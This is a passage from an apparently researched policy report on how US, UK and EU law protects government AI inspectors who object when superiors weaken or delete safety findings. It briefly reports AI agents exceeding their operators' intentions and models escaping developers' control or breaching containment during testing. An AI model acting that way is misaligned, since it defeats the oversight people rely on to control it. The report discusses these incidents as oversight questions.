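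Several unions and advocacy groups have sued. The Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower organisation, argues in its *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 24 June, that Congress meant the phrase about policy-making posts to cover only political appointees. If the courts agree, the president could not use that phrase to remove a career inspector's protection. The group also argues that the government can't take away existing employees' job protections without notice and a hearing. Bednar thinks these arguments may succeed in the lower courts but will meet more resistance at the Supreme Court.

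### Who enforces the law now?

Congress tried to make the Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board independent by allowing the president to dismiss their leaders only for specified failings. In February 2025 Trump dismissed Special Counsel Hampton Dellinger and board member Cathy Harris without claiming any such failing.

A judge temporarily restored Dellinger to his post. Dellinger then challenged the mass dismissal of probationary employees, and the board granted his request to suspend more than 5,000 dismissals at the Agriculture Department for 45 days. In March an appeals court allowed Trump to remove him, and he gave up his lawsuit. Under new leadership, the office dropped the probationary employees' complaints. An inspector with a good case could likewise lose the official pursuing it.

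Harris's dismissal also left the board with too few members to decide cases from the spring of 2025 until October. Its administrative judges kept working, but nobody could rule on appeals from their decisions. The board had also been unable to rule from 2017 to 2022, and more than 3,000 cases had piled up.

The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* makes it much harder to argue that either agency's leaders have legal protection from dismissal. A board member who considers ruling for an inspector must now assume that the president can fire them for it. Some decisions may still go against the government, because administrative judges hear most cases first and the federal courts can overturn the board, as they twice did for Chambers.

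Employees who distrust the complaint system may still have to use it. Immigration judges, who are Justice Department employees, sued over a policy restricting their public speeches and argued that the dispute belonged in a federal court. In May 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a lower court's ruling that had allowed their case to proceed, according to *Supreme Court sides with Trump in dispute over immigration judges’ speech restrictions* (Associated Press, 2026). The lower court had raised doubts about whether the complaint system still worked as Congress intended. *‘Gagged’ immigration judges return to Supreme Court, asserting ‘First Amendment black hole’* (Wagner, 2026) reports that the judges returned to the Supreme Court in November, saying that courts in different regions now disagreed. An inspector forbidden by superiors to speak publicly could face the same problem.

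The administration has also argued more broadly that Article II of the Constitution lets the president dismiss some employees without following civil service law at all. If that is right, a whistleblower's case could fail before anyone examined the reason for the dismissal. In October 2026, Judge Jesse Furman in New York rejected the argument, writing that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. The Federal Circuit, which hears many appeals from the board, agreed in June to consider the issue with all its judges (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*).

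### Do the new AI whistleblower laws help?

Lawmakers have written whistleblower rules specifically for AI, but designed them for developers' employees. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to punish employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects those employees if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's other requirements. The law reserves the term "catastrophic" for harm such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

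Government inspectors don't work for the developer, even when they test a model in its offices, so SB 53 doesn't protect them from their own superiors. The law may still help them do their job, because a developer's employee can report a danger to a federal authority, and inspectors could use that information to decide what to test. A developer's employee on loan to the government might keep some protection from reprisal by the developer, but not by the agency.

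Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect workers who report breaches of federal law, certain security weaknesses, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. They could complain to the Labor Department and go to court if it didn't decide within 180 days. Employers couldn't use an arbitration agreement to stop them.

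The bill would protect a developer's tester who reported that the company had ignored the six successful trials, and the tester would not have to show that the government had done anything wrong. An inspector at CAISSI who reported the same result would still have to rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act, because the bill is aimed at private employers and does not clearly cover federal agencies. The bill might cover people who test models for a private evaluator under a government contract, because it protects independent contractors and defines "employer" broadly.

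## Whom may an inspector tell when the evidence is secret?

The Whistleblower Protection Act favours inspectors who give specific evidence, but specific evidence about an unreleased model is usually secret, either as the developer's commercial secret or because the government has classified it. An inspector who gives either kind to a reporter will usually lose the Act's protection. Inspectors can still give company secrets to an inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress. Who may lawfully receive classified evidence depends on which agency classified it and which agency employs the inspector.

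### Company secrets and the air marshal

The U.S. *Trade Secrets Act* makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose, without legal authority, information from their work that "concerns or relates to" a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or style of work. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and must lose their jobs. The Act almost certainly covers the design of a model's safeguards. It may also cover an inspector's own results, such as the hospital example's six successes in ten trials, because they show how the developer's product works.

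Prosecutors must prove that the employee knew the information was confidential, but according to the Justice Department's *Protection Of Government Property*, an official agency policy against disclosing it can be enough to make it confidential. The Trade Secrets Act also applies to company employees who join an agency under one federal exchange program, even after they leave. An engineer on loan from industry could therefore be prosecuted for a disclosure without clearly having a civil servant's protection from reprisal.

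The whistleblower law does not protect disclosures to the press that are "specifically prohibited by law". The leading case on those words concerns Robert MacLean, an air marshal who guarded passenger flights against hijackers. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed its marshals on a possible al Qaeda plot. A few days later it sent MacLean a text message cancelling all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. MacLean thought the cancellation was dangerous and illegal. A supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels, and an agent in the inspector general's office told him nothing could be done.

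MacLean then told a reporter. Several members of Congress criticised the cancellations, and the TSA put marshals back on the flights within 24 hours of the story. The agency dismissed MacLean in April 2006, after he admitted being the source, because its regulations forbade revealing where marshals were deployed.

In *Dep't of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean* (2015), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that a regulation is not "law" in this part of the whistleblower statute. Otherwise an agency could defeat the statute by writing a rule against whistleblowing. Seven justices also held that the law behind the TSA's regulations did not itself prohibit the disclosure, because it left the agency to decide what to forbid. Justice Sonia Sotomayor disagreed on that point and observed that Congress could avoid the result by adding a few words to ban disclosure outright. Congress could put the same words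 in a law on AI testing.

The ruling came nearly nine years after MacLean lost his job, and it helps AI inspectors less than it helped him. An agency rule against discussing test results doesn't remove their protection, but the Trade Secrets Act may, because it is a statute. The Federal Circuit's earlier decision in the case, *MacLean v. Department of Homeland Security* (2013), placed the Act "squarely" among the laws that remove protection, citing a 1993 ruling by the Merit Systems Protection Board. The Federal Circuit mentioned the Act only as a comparison, and the Supreme Court did not discuss the point, but an inspector would take a large risk by disclosing trade secrets on that basis.

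An inspector could try to leave the secret out. The government told the Supreme Court that the TSA did not have to forbid employees from revealing that marshals would miss important flights, as long as they didn't say which ones. An inspector might tell a reporter that a superior had deleted a dangerous result, without naming the model or describing the attack. Such a vague account would be less likely to show a substantial and specific danger, so the inspector would have to rely on the deletion itself as the wrongdoing.

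Inspectors also take a risk if they decide for themselves what is secret. The TSA sent its message to MacLean's phone unencrypted and labelled it sensitive only later. The Federal Circuit still held that his belief that the message wasn't secret was no defence to the agency's charge.

Reports inside the government are much safer than public disclosures. The U.S. Code's exception for legally prohibited disclosures applies to public ones, but not to reports to an inspector general, the Special Counsel or an employee the agency head has chosen to receive them. Nor does it cover unclassified information given to Congress. Prosecution for such a report also seems unlikely, because the Trade Secrets Act forbids only disclosures "not authorized by law", although the whistleblower provisions don't mention that Act by name.

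### What a confidentiality agreement can forbid

Agencies can ask inspectors to sign confidentiality agreements, but those agreements can't limit them to reporting misconduct to a single recipient. *OSC's Enforcement of the Anti-Gag Order Provision in Whistleblower Law* (Office of Special Counsel, 2017) describes two police officers at the Federal Emergency Management Agency who told a Justice Department investigator about a supervisor's alleged misconduct. The agency disciplined them under a directive that allowed such reports only to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. OSC found the directive unlawful and had the discipline reversed.

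The Office of Personnel Management's *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026), published on 27 May, proposes a standard agreement for federal employees. It would cover "sensitive, pre-decisional or deliberative material", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Takes Aim at Press Leaks With NDAs for Federal Workers*. An inspector's draft finding would fit that description. Each agency would decide whether to require the form. SHRM's *White House Proposes Governmentwide NDA for Federal Workers* reports that the proposed agreement calls signing voluntary but warns that employees who refuse may lose their jobs and be barred from federal work.

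The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) says the form would only record duties that employees already have and would preserve their whistleblower rights. OPM argues in *A well-functioning organization* that people need confidentiality to discuss decisions candidly. That applies to inspectors too, since colleagues may be slower to criticise a draft if they expect to read their comments in the press.

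PEER (2026), a group that supports public employees who report environmental wrongdoing, objects that the draft leaves the Office of Special Counsel out of the notice that every such agreement must carry. The omission could be a drafting error, but the notice is meant to tell employees where they can still report wrongdoing. PEER argues that requiring staff to sign the defective form could break the law.

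Even a properly worded nondisclosure agreement is not a statute, so breaking it does not by itself remove whistleblower protection. The Federal Circuit treated the agreement MacLean had signed as fair warning that he could be dismissed, but still sent his whistleblower claim back to the board.

### Classified evidence in a civilian agency

A CAISSI inspector may take classified evidence of wrongdoing or public danger to an inspector general or the Special Counsel. The whistleblower law also requires the commerce secretary to ensure that staff know how to do this lawfully.

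Taking the evidence to Congress is harder. The law protects the inspector only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and the information doesn't reveal intelligence sources or methods. The intelligence community is a group of 18 agencies and offices that includes the National Security Agency (NSA). The inspector could give the hospital result to a cleared member of the House science committee's staff if the commerce secretary had classified it, but could not rely on this provision if the NSA had.

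### The "urgent concern" procedure

Intelligence staff have their own procedure for telling Congress about an "urgent concern", meaning a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, breach of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) sets out the steps.

The employee first complains to the inspector general, who decides whether the matter meets the definition. If it does, the inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. A credible complaint goes to the director of national intelligence, who has seven more days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee can still take it to the committees but must follow the director's instructions for doing so securely. The procedure sets no deadline for those instructions.

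The inspector general can end the process by ruling that the concern isn't urgent, and the director can hold up a complaint by not giving instructions. The law doesn't let the employee challenge either decision in court.

In the six months to March 2026, the inspector general received seven of these complaints and sent none to Congress. Three did not meet the definition, one was withdrawn, one remained open, and two came from people who had no right to use the procedure. One of those two people worked outside the intelligence community. A CAISSI inspector who saw the NSA soften a joint finding would probably be ineligible for the same reason.

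The inspector general rejected another complaint because it concerned an employment dispute rather than an intelligence activity. An NSA inspector would have a stronger argument because the NSA would be running the test, but measuring a commercial model's abilities may not be an intelligence activity.

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

In May 2025 somebody in the intelligence community filed an urgent-concern complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence. It reached Congress on 2 February 2026. *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (Klepper, 2026) reports that the complainant's lawyer put the delay at eight months. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, put it at more than nine months.

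The acting inspector general had found the claims about Gabbard not credible but had reached no conclusion on an allegation about another agency, according to Newser's *After 8 Months, Complaint About Gabbard Still Sits in Safe*. The complainant was still entitled to approach the committees, but needed instructions from Gabbard, the subject of the complaint. The complainant still had no instructions by 24 February, according to the Democrats' letter of that date, included in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). According to the letter, Gabbard said her acting general counsel had never told her the instructions were outstanding. Her aides said they had provided the necessary guidance.

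Klepper reports that Gabbard's office called the complaint "completely baseless" and said its classified details had made the review much harder. Outsiders can't judge the allegations, and even the legislators received a heavily redacted complaint. Gabbard's office refused to show them the full intelligence report behind it, citing executive privilege, which normally protects a president's confidential discussions with advisers.

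A different inspector general might have ended the case much earlier. Christopher Fox, who took over the post before the complaint reached Congress, wrote that he would "likely determine" that the same allegations were not an urgent concern (quoted in Newsday, 2026). Under the procedure, such a ruling would have kept the complaint from the committees.

The director's role has since become more awkward for AI inspectors, because Jay Clayton, who now holds that post, also heads the Super Intelligence Force. An NSA inspector who wanted to tell Congress that the Force had suppressed a finding would need Clayton's instructions if the inspector general doubted the claim.

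### Losing a security clearance

Managers can end an inspector's work on classified tests by revoking the inspector's security clearance. An employee whose job requires a clearance may then lose the job as well. The Merit Systems Protection Board can't help much, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board may not review whether the government was right to deny a clearance.

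A separate law forbids agencies from revoking a clearance to punish a lawful disclosure. Intelligence employees and contractors must first use their own agency's complaint process. If they lose, they can ask the Intelligence Community Inspector General to convene an outside panel, which considers whether the agency made a clear error. The same panels hear complaints about other reprisals.

In the six months to March 2026, the inspector general received five requests for a panel, closed three and still had 28 under evaluation. The office also finished six investigations of alleged reprisal, partly confirming one and rejecting five. Four of the six dated from 2023, judging by their case numbers. An inspector who loses a clearance should expect a long wait, though these figures don't show whether the rejected complaints deserved to succeed.

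The law that protects intelligence staff from reprisal also covers contractors' employees. Under the U.S. Code, a company may not retaliate against an employee even if an agency official asks it to, unless the official has the authority to order the action and gives the company no choice.

### What an inspector loses when testing moves

The table shows where inspectors can lawfully take evidence of wrongdoing or public danger. Anyone who receives classified evidence must be entitled to see it.

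| Recipient | Company secret, civilian inspector | Classified evidence, civilian inspector | Classified evidence, intelligence inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Yes, as part of the job | Yes, if cleared for it | Yes, if cleared for it |
| Inspector general | Yes | Yes, by a secure route | Yes, by a secure route |
| Special Counsel | Yes | Yes, by a secure route | No |
| Congressional committee | Yes | Only if a non-intelligence agency classified it and it reveals no sources or methods | Intelligence committees, through the urgent-concern procedure |
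| Press | No | No | No |
| Developer | Its own secrets, but not a competitor's | Only with the agency's permission | Only with the agency's permission |

If the government moved the hospital test from CAISSI to the NSA, an inspector employed there could no longer take a reprisal complaint to the Special Counsel or the Merit Systems Protection Board. The inspector would also lose direct access to the committees that oversee the Commerce Department. They could approach only the intelligence committees, and only if the complaint met a narrower definition.

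Inspectors who stayed at CAISSI would also lose some protection if the NSA classified the results, as it could under the cyber-testing process in the June 2026 executive order. They would still be civilian employees with access to the Special Counsel and the board, but they could no longer rely on the whistleblower law when showing those results to Congress. They could still send a committee an unclassified complaint that someone had deleted a finding, but its members would have no numbers to check.

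The move would give an inspector with a strong case one advantage. The intelligence committees already have secure rooms and cleared staff, and they might be better informed than the science committee.

### The case for narrow channels

A leaked method for breaking into hospital networks can't be recalled, and an attacker may use it before hospitals have repaired the weakness. In MacLean's case, the government similarly warned that protecting him would leave secrets to the individual judgment of 60,000 TSA employees, most of whom would not know all the reasons for a security decision. The Supreme Court called these concerns legitimate but said that Congress or the president would have to address them. Like those employees, an AI inspector might not know the full situation, such as that the NSA was already helping the developer fix the weakness. Developers might also withhold their most capable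 models if any inspector could decide who else should learn about them.

Some material needs tighter limits even within Congress. Fox wrote that the intelligence report in the Gabbard complaint was the most sensitive his office had received in such a case. According to KRDO, officials would ordinarily have described it only orally to the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on the intelligence committees.

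These arguments justify limiting who may receive the evidence, but they don't require the official under complaint to control access to those people. Before any dispute arose, the government could name the recipients, such as two cleared staff members on each relevant committee and one investigator who understands AI testing. It could give every inspector their names, a secure way to reach them and standing instructions for the most sensitive material. The director of national intelligence would still set the security rules, but couldn't delay a particular complaint by failing to issue them.

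Congress already requires the heads of civilian agencies to tell staff how to disclose classified information lawfully. The commerce secretary could also designate an official to receive such disclosures, but inspectors might not trust someone the secretary chose.

Choosing recipients in advance wouldn't guarantee that they saw all the evidence. The administration could still claim executive privilege over a test report, as Gabbard's office did with the intelligence report. But the committee would know promptly that an inspector had objected, and could ask for the report while the test results still mattered.

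## What protects inspectors in the United Kingdom and the European Union?

British AI inspectors work for a ministry, much as CAISI's do, and no law requires ministers to pass the inspectors' findings to Parliament. The European Union's inspectors work for a regulator that can demand documents from developers and fine them. A panel of outside experts can warn the regulator about a dangerous model, and the regulator must then decide within two weeks whether to act.

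### Who controls UK AISI?

No Act of Parliament defines UK AISI's duties. UK AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the department. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, attends cabinet and holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department.

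The move brings the inspectors closer to the prime minister. But the Cabinet Office also leads the civil service's adoption of AI, so a finding against a widely used model could embarrass the inspectors' own department. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

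Developers decide whether UK AISI gets a model before release. The minister otherwise has the final say over what the institute tests and publishes, though its staff presumably make most of the choices. Ministers can also redirect its work without a vote. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he explained the change in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, stressing weapons, cyberattacks and crime (Kyle, 2025).

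No public account describes a British minister suppressing or rewriting a UK AISI finding. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement of 7 September, Narayan (2026) told the Commons about AI agents that had gone beyond their operators' intentions, including in incidents that UK AISI had reported. He also cited the institute's published finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. This record is fairly open, but the minister chose what to tell Parliament, and no law requires him to report future findings.

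### The Civil Service Code

The Civil Service Code, which has its legal basis in a 2010 Act, requires officials to present facts accurately and forbids them to ignore inconvenient ones. In the earlier hypothetical case, an editor who replaced the 24 percent success rate with "limited capability" might be breaking the Code.

An inspector would first raise a concern with a line manager or a "nominated officer", a colleague outside the management line who advises staff on the Civil Service Code. The department must consider the concern and may not penalise the inspector for raising it. If the answer is unreasonable, the inspector can go to the independent Civil Service Commission, which can also accept complaints directly. The Commission can require information from the department and recommend a remedy, but it can't order one.

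The Code binds only civil servants, so the Commission can't rule on a minister's own decision to hold back a report. The Code also doesn't help much with an honest technical disagreement, such as whether 50 runs are enough. An official who still can't accept an instruction after using these procedures is expected to resign.

In Britain's best-known case of written dissent by a technical expert, Brian Jones wrote to his superiors in September 2002 that the government's draft dossier on Iraq overstated some of the evidence. Jones led the Defence Intelligence Staff's experts on chemical and biological weapons. His superiors overruled him, partly because of a secret report that his team had not seen, and the government published the dossier days later. Lord Butler's 2004 inquiry concluded that Jones had been right to raise concerns about how the dossier presented the claim that Iraq could use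 chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes. His memo gave the inquiry a dated record of what the experts had thought.

### Whistleblowing and official secrets

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects civil servants, and most contractors and agency staff, from reprisal. It covers information that a worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show certain wrongs or dangers. These include a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to somebody's health or safety, and the deliberate concealment of any of them.

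In one respect this law suits AI inspectors better than the US Whistleblower Protection Act, because it also covers dangers that don't involve the government's conduct. A British inspector could rely on it to report that a private company's model gave working help with an attack on hospitals in six of ten trials. The statement "this model is unsafe" alone would probably not be protected, as in the United States. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a disclosure must contain enough specific facts to be capable of showing one of the listed wrongs.

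The inspector might still have trouble showing that the danger was "likely". In a case about legal obligations, a tribunal interpreted that word to mean more probable than not. An attack on a hospital might be unlikely in any given year but still serious enough to justify a warning.

UK law protects workers most readily when they report to their employer and sets stricter conditions for reports to outsiders. A worker who reports to a "prescribed person" must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within the subjects listed for that person. Prescribed persons include members of the House of Commons and the head of the National Audit Office, whose subjects include the proper conduct of public business. A report that a result was deleted fits that description more easily than a report that a model is dangerous. A worker who goes to the press must meet further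 conditions, which usually include having reported the matter internally first or having good reason to fear reprisal.

An employment tribunal can award unlimited compensation for reprisal, but it can't make the department restore a finding.

The Act gives no protection if the disclosure is itself a crime. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, civil servants and government contractors can go to prison for up to two years for damaging disclosures about defence, security, intelligence or international relations, or for unauthorised disclosures that help somebody commit an offence. Disclosing a transcript of a model planning a network attack could fall into the last category. An unauthorised disclosure to an MP is no safer under this law than one to a reporter.

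The 1989 Act has no public interest defence. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed this in *R v Shayler* (2002), the case of a former MI5 officer who gave documents to a newspaper. The judges reasoned that he could have taken his concerns to authorised officials or asked for permission to publish. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended a public interest defence and an independent commissioner to investigate officials' concerns. Parliament included neither in the National Security Act 2023.

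The whistleblowing law does not cover staff of MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. Moving a test from UK AISI to GCHQ would therefore weaken an inspector's position, much as moving one from CAISI to the NSA would. Transformer reports that UK AISI already works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, and that a former GCHQ chief AI officer became the institute's interim director in September 2025.

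### Can the inspectors reach Parliament?

The National Audit Office has firmer independence than a US inspector general. Its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, serves a single ten-year term, and only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can end it early. The office reports to Parliament and has a legal right to departments' documents. It could examine how UK AISI clears its reports, but its remit is how departments spend money, and it may not question the merits of policy. No known audit has examined whether anyone weakened one of the institute's findings.

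Select committees can question ministers and officials, but the government's guidance says that civil servants give evidence on behalf of ministers and under their directions. Ministers also decide which official appears. Under the guidance, an inspector who privately thought that a report had understated a risk would be expected to defend the department's position. Parliament can treat reprisal against a witness as contempt, but it has few practical ways to punish contempt.

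The UK's rules on public money offer a useful model. The senior official in each department must ask for a written direction if a minister wants to spend money in a way that is improper, unworkable or poor value. The official then follows the direction and sends the papers to the National Audit Office, which normally informs the Public Accounts Committee. The minister still makes the decision, but Parliament learns of the objection. No equivalent rule applies when a minister overrules an AI inspector's advice to publish.

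### Proposals for a statutory footing

In November 2024 Kyle promised a bill that would make developers' testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers. Two years later the government had not introduced the bill, and two parliamentary committees had made their own requests for legislation.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an independent statutory body to oversee AI companies and act as a central contact for people with concerns, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models. It also notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when "public and company safety assessments differ".

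Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes the business committee's proposal, in which ministers decide what risks are acceptable, UK AISI supplies the evidence, and a separate regulator enforces the rules. The institute would not have to punish the companies whose cooperation it needs, but this separation alone would not stop a minister from editing the evidence. The committee also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, but the witnesses who described pressure to keep quiet were former employees of AI companies.

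According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lionel Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for UK AISI during a House of Lords debate on a cybersecurity bill. The government has not firmly committed to such powers. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary" and compared the institute's task with that of the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors. The 1833 Act let those inspectors enter mills and required them to report to the home secretary twice a year, and the government presented their reports to Parliament. UK AISI's staff have no such power or duty.

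### The EU AI Office and its staff

The AI Office is part of the directorate-general for digital policy at the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its officials answer through that hierarchy to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information and evaluate models itself. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. A finding therefore has more direct consequences in Brussels than in London or Washington, which gives developers and governments more reason to press for a softer one.

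The EU's Staff Regulations, the employment law for its officials, contain something close to a dissent procedure. Under Article 21a, an official who thinks an order is irregular or likely to cause serious difficulties must tell their superior, who must reply in writing if the objection was in writing. An official who finds the reply unreasonable must take the question to the next level up. If that manager confirms the order in writing, the official must obey unless the order is manifestly illegal or breaches safety standards. An inspector whose manager ordered the removal of the six successful trials could use this procedure to put an objection on record within the office. But the procedure applies to orders, so it wouldn't cover a manager who rewrote the text directly.

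Under the whistleblowing rules in Articles 22a to 22c, officials must report suspected illegal activity that harms the EU's interests, or a colleague's serious breach of professional duty. They can go to a superior, the director-general, the Commission's secretary-general or OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. If they have done that and allowed reasonable time for action, they can take the matter to the president of the European Parliament, the Court of Auditors (which audits EU spending) or the European Ombudsman (who investigates maladministration). The institution may not punish an official who acts honestly and reasonably.

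This gives an EU inspector a lawful way to reach the legislature that staff at CAISI and UK AISI don't have in quite the same form. In 1998 the Commission suspended Paul van Buitenen, an internal auditor, after he gave a member of the European Parliament documents about suspected fraud. The whole Commission resigned in March 1999 after an independent report. The EU added whistleblowing rules to the Staff Regulations in 2004, but they don't cover danger to the public as such. An official could report that a manager had dishonestly deleted a result, but not that the Commission had taken an accurate result too lightly.

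The AI Office also has a "Whistleblower Tool", which Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* lists among the ways to report suspected breaches of the AI Act. The Commission designed it for people who work with or for model developers, not for AI Office inspectors with complaints about the Office itself.

### How a "qualified alert" works

The *EU AI Act* also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's test for systemic risk. A model is presumed to meet that test if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation.

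The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how panel members prepare alerts. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative. If they need documents from a developer, the member in charge, called the rapporteur, can ask the AI Office to obtain them, provided a third of the panel agrees. The office must decide within two weeks and give reasons if it refuses. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may see the documents.

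More than half the panel must then vote for the alert, or 31 members when all 60 seats are filled. Most of them would have to trust the three colleagues who had seen the confidential evidence. The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the developer. The panel sends it through a secure system and can later correct or withdraw it.

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or ask the developer to take measures. If it chooses none of these, it closes the alert. It can ask the panel for more information, and the alert then doesn't count as complete until the panel answers. An office reluctant to act could use these requests to delay its decision.

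If the office acts on an alert, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, and three panel members then advise the Commission. If the office closes the alert, the regulation doesn't expressly require it to explain why, although it must give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for documents. No one has to send the alert to the European Parliament. The panel publishes its opinions and recommendations, except for trade secrets, confidential business information and the EU's "strategic interests", but the regulation doesn't specify whether alerts count as opinions or recommendations.

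The procedure checks the AI Office but does not protect its inspectors. Only the panel can raise an alert, and an official who gave the panel a confidential finding without permission would risk punishment. The exception is a panel expert whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model. If the office ignored the result, that expert could suggest an alert to the other panel members, within the limits of confidentiality.

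### How independent is the panel?

Panel members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from anyone. They can't work for a model developer during their term, and they must publish their interests. The regulation also restricts contracts with developers, but it doesn't make clear whether every contract disqualifies an expert or only one that could affect their judgment. This ambiguity matters for people who work at private evaluators.

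The Commission nevertheless controls much of the panel's work. It appoints members for two-year terms, chooses the chair after hearing the panel's recommendation, and provides the secretariat jointly with its own research centre. It can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality. An unwelcome alert is not a ground for dismissal, but the Commission could decline to renew a member's term. It pays members only for tasks the AI Office requested, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative are not paid for it. Most members have jobs elsewhere, which probably protects them better than any of these rules.

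Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the scientific panel's alerts to monitor models from August 2025 until its full powers began a year later. But it appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

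By late November 2026 the Commission had announced no qualified alert. The panel instead held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control, then supplied questions for the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment and what they had changed since. The AI Office was already investigating, so an alert would have added little. The alert power will be properly tested only when the panel sees a danger and the office would prefer not to act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing.

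### Comparison with the United States

| Question | United States (CAISI) | United Kingdom (UK AISI) | European Union (AI Office) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the office demand access to a model? | No | No | Yes |
| Must it send findings to the legislature? | No | No | No |
| Can staff get a written answer to an objection? | No known procedure | Through a complaint under the Code, if it alleges a breach | Yes, if they object in writing to an order |
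| Who can remove the main outside watchdog? | The president | Parliament | The EU's Court of Justice |
| Does whistleblower law cover danger from a private model? | Possibly, if the government's conduct is involved | Yes, if the danger is likely enough | Not in the staff rules |
| Can outside experts force a decision? | No | No | Yes, but not a particular decision |

UK AISI's advantage over CAISI comes mainly from money, staff and ministers' trust. Its inspectors have somewhat better whistleblower protection than their American counterparts, but no more right to send their legislature a finding that the executive wants to withhold. A government that stopped trusting the institute could move it, shrink it or keep its reports private without changing the law.

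Members of the EU's panel can raise an alarm from outside, so no inspector has to risk a career to do it. A similar panel in Britain or the United States could work even without a regulator, if its alerts went to a legislative committee as well as to the testing office. It would still need access to the evidence, which developers and the government control in both countries.

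## What would happen today to a finding that a model is unsafe, and would the 2026 bills change it?

An invented case can show how the American protections would work together. On day 0, a Monday, a CAISSI inspector finds that an unreleased model gave working help with a specific attack on hospital computer networks in six of ten trials. The inspector concludes that the model would seriously help an attacker. The developer plans to release the model on day 10, the Thursday of the following week. The inspector's superior deletes the conclusion from the report. No agency has classified the results.

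Only the developer, the commerce secretary or the president could delay the release. The secretary could restrict the model, as his department did in June 2026 when it used an export-control power against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The president could tell him to do so. Anyone else the inspector approaches can only try to persuade one of them.

### How much time would the inspector have?

Ten days between a finding and a release is long by recent standards. UK AISI had less than a week in total to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The voluntary American framework gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with selected partners. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access at least 21 days before release.

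Those periods have to cover testing, drafting and clearance. Under a voluntary industry standard, biological tests should often take 20 business days, or 28 calendar days. Tests of that length would end two days before a 30-day window closed and a week after a 21-day one. Cyber tests may go faster, and a partner stage may add some time before the public release. Even so, many inspectors would have fewer than ten days left to object.

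### What could happen by day 10?

The table gives the earliest realistic date for each existing route.

| Route | Earliest result | Could it delay the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Head of CAISSI or NIST | Day 0: Arvind Raman, who holds both posts, hears the objection | Only by persuading the developer or the secretary |
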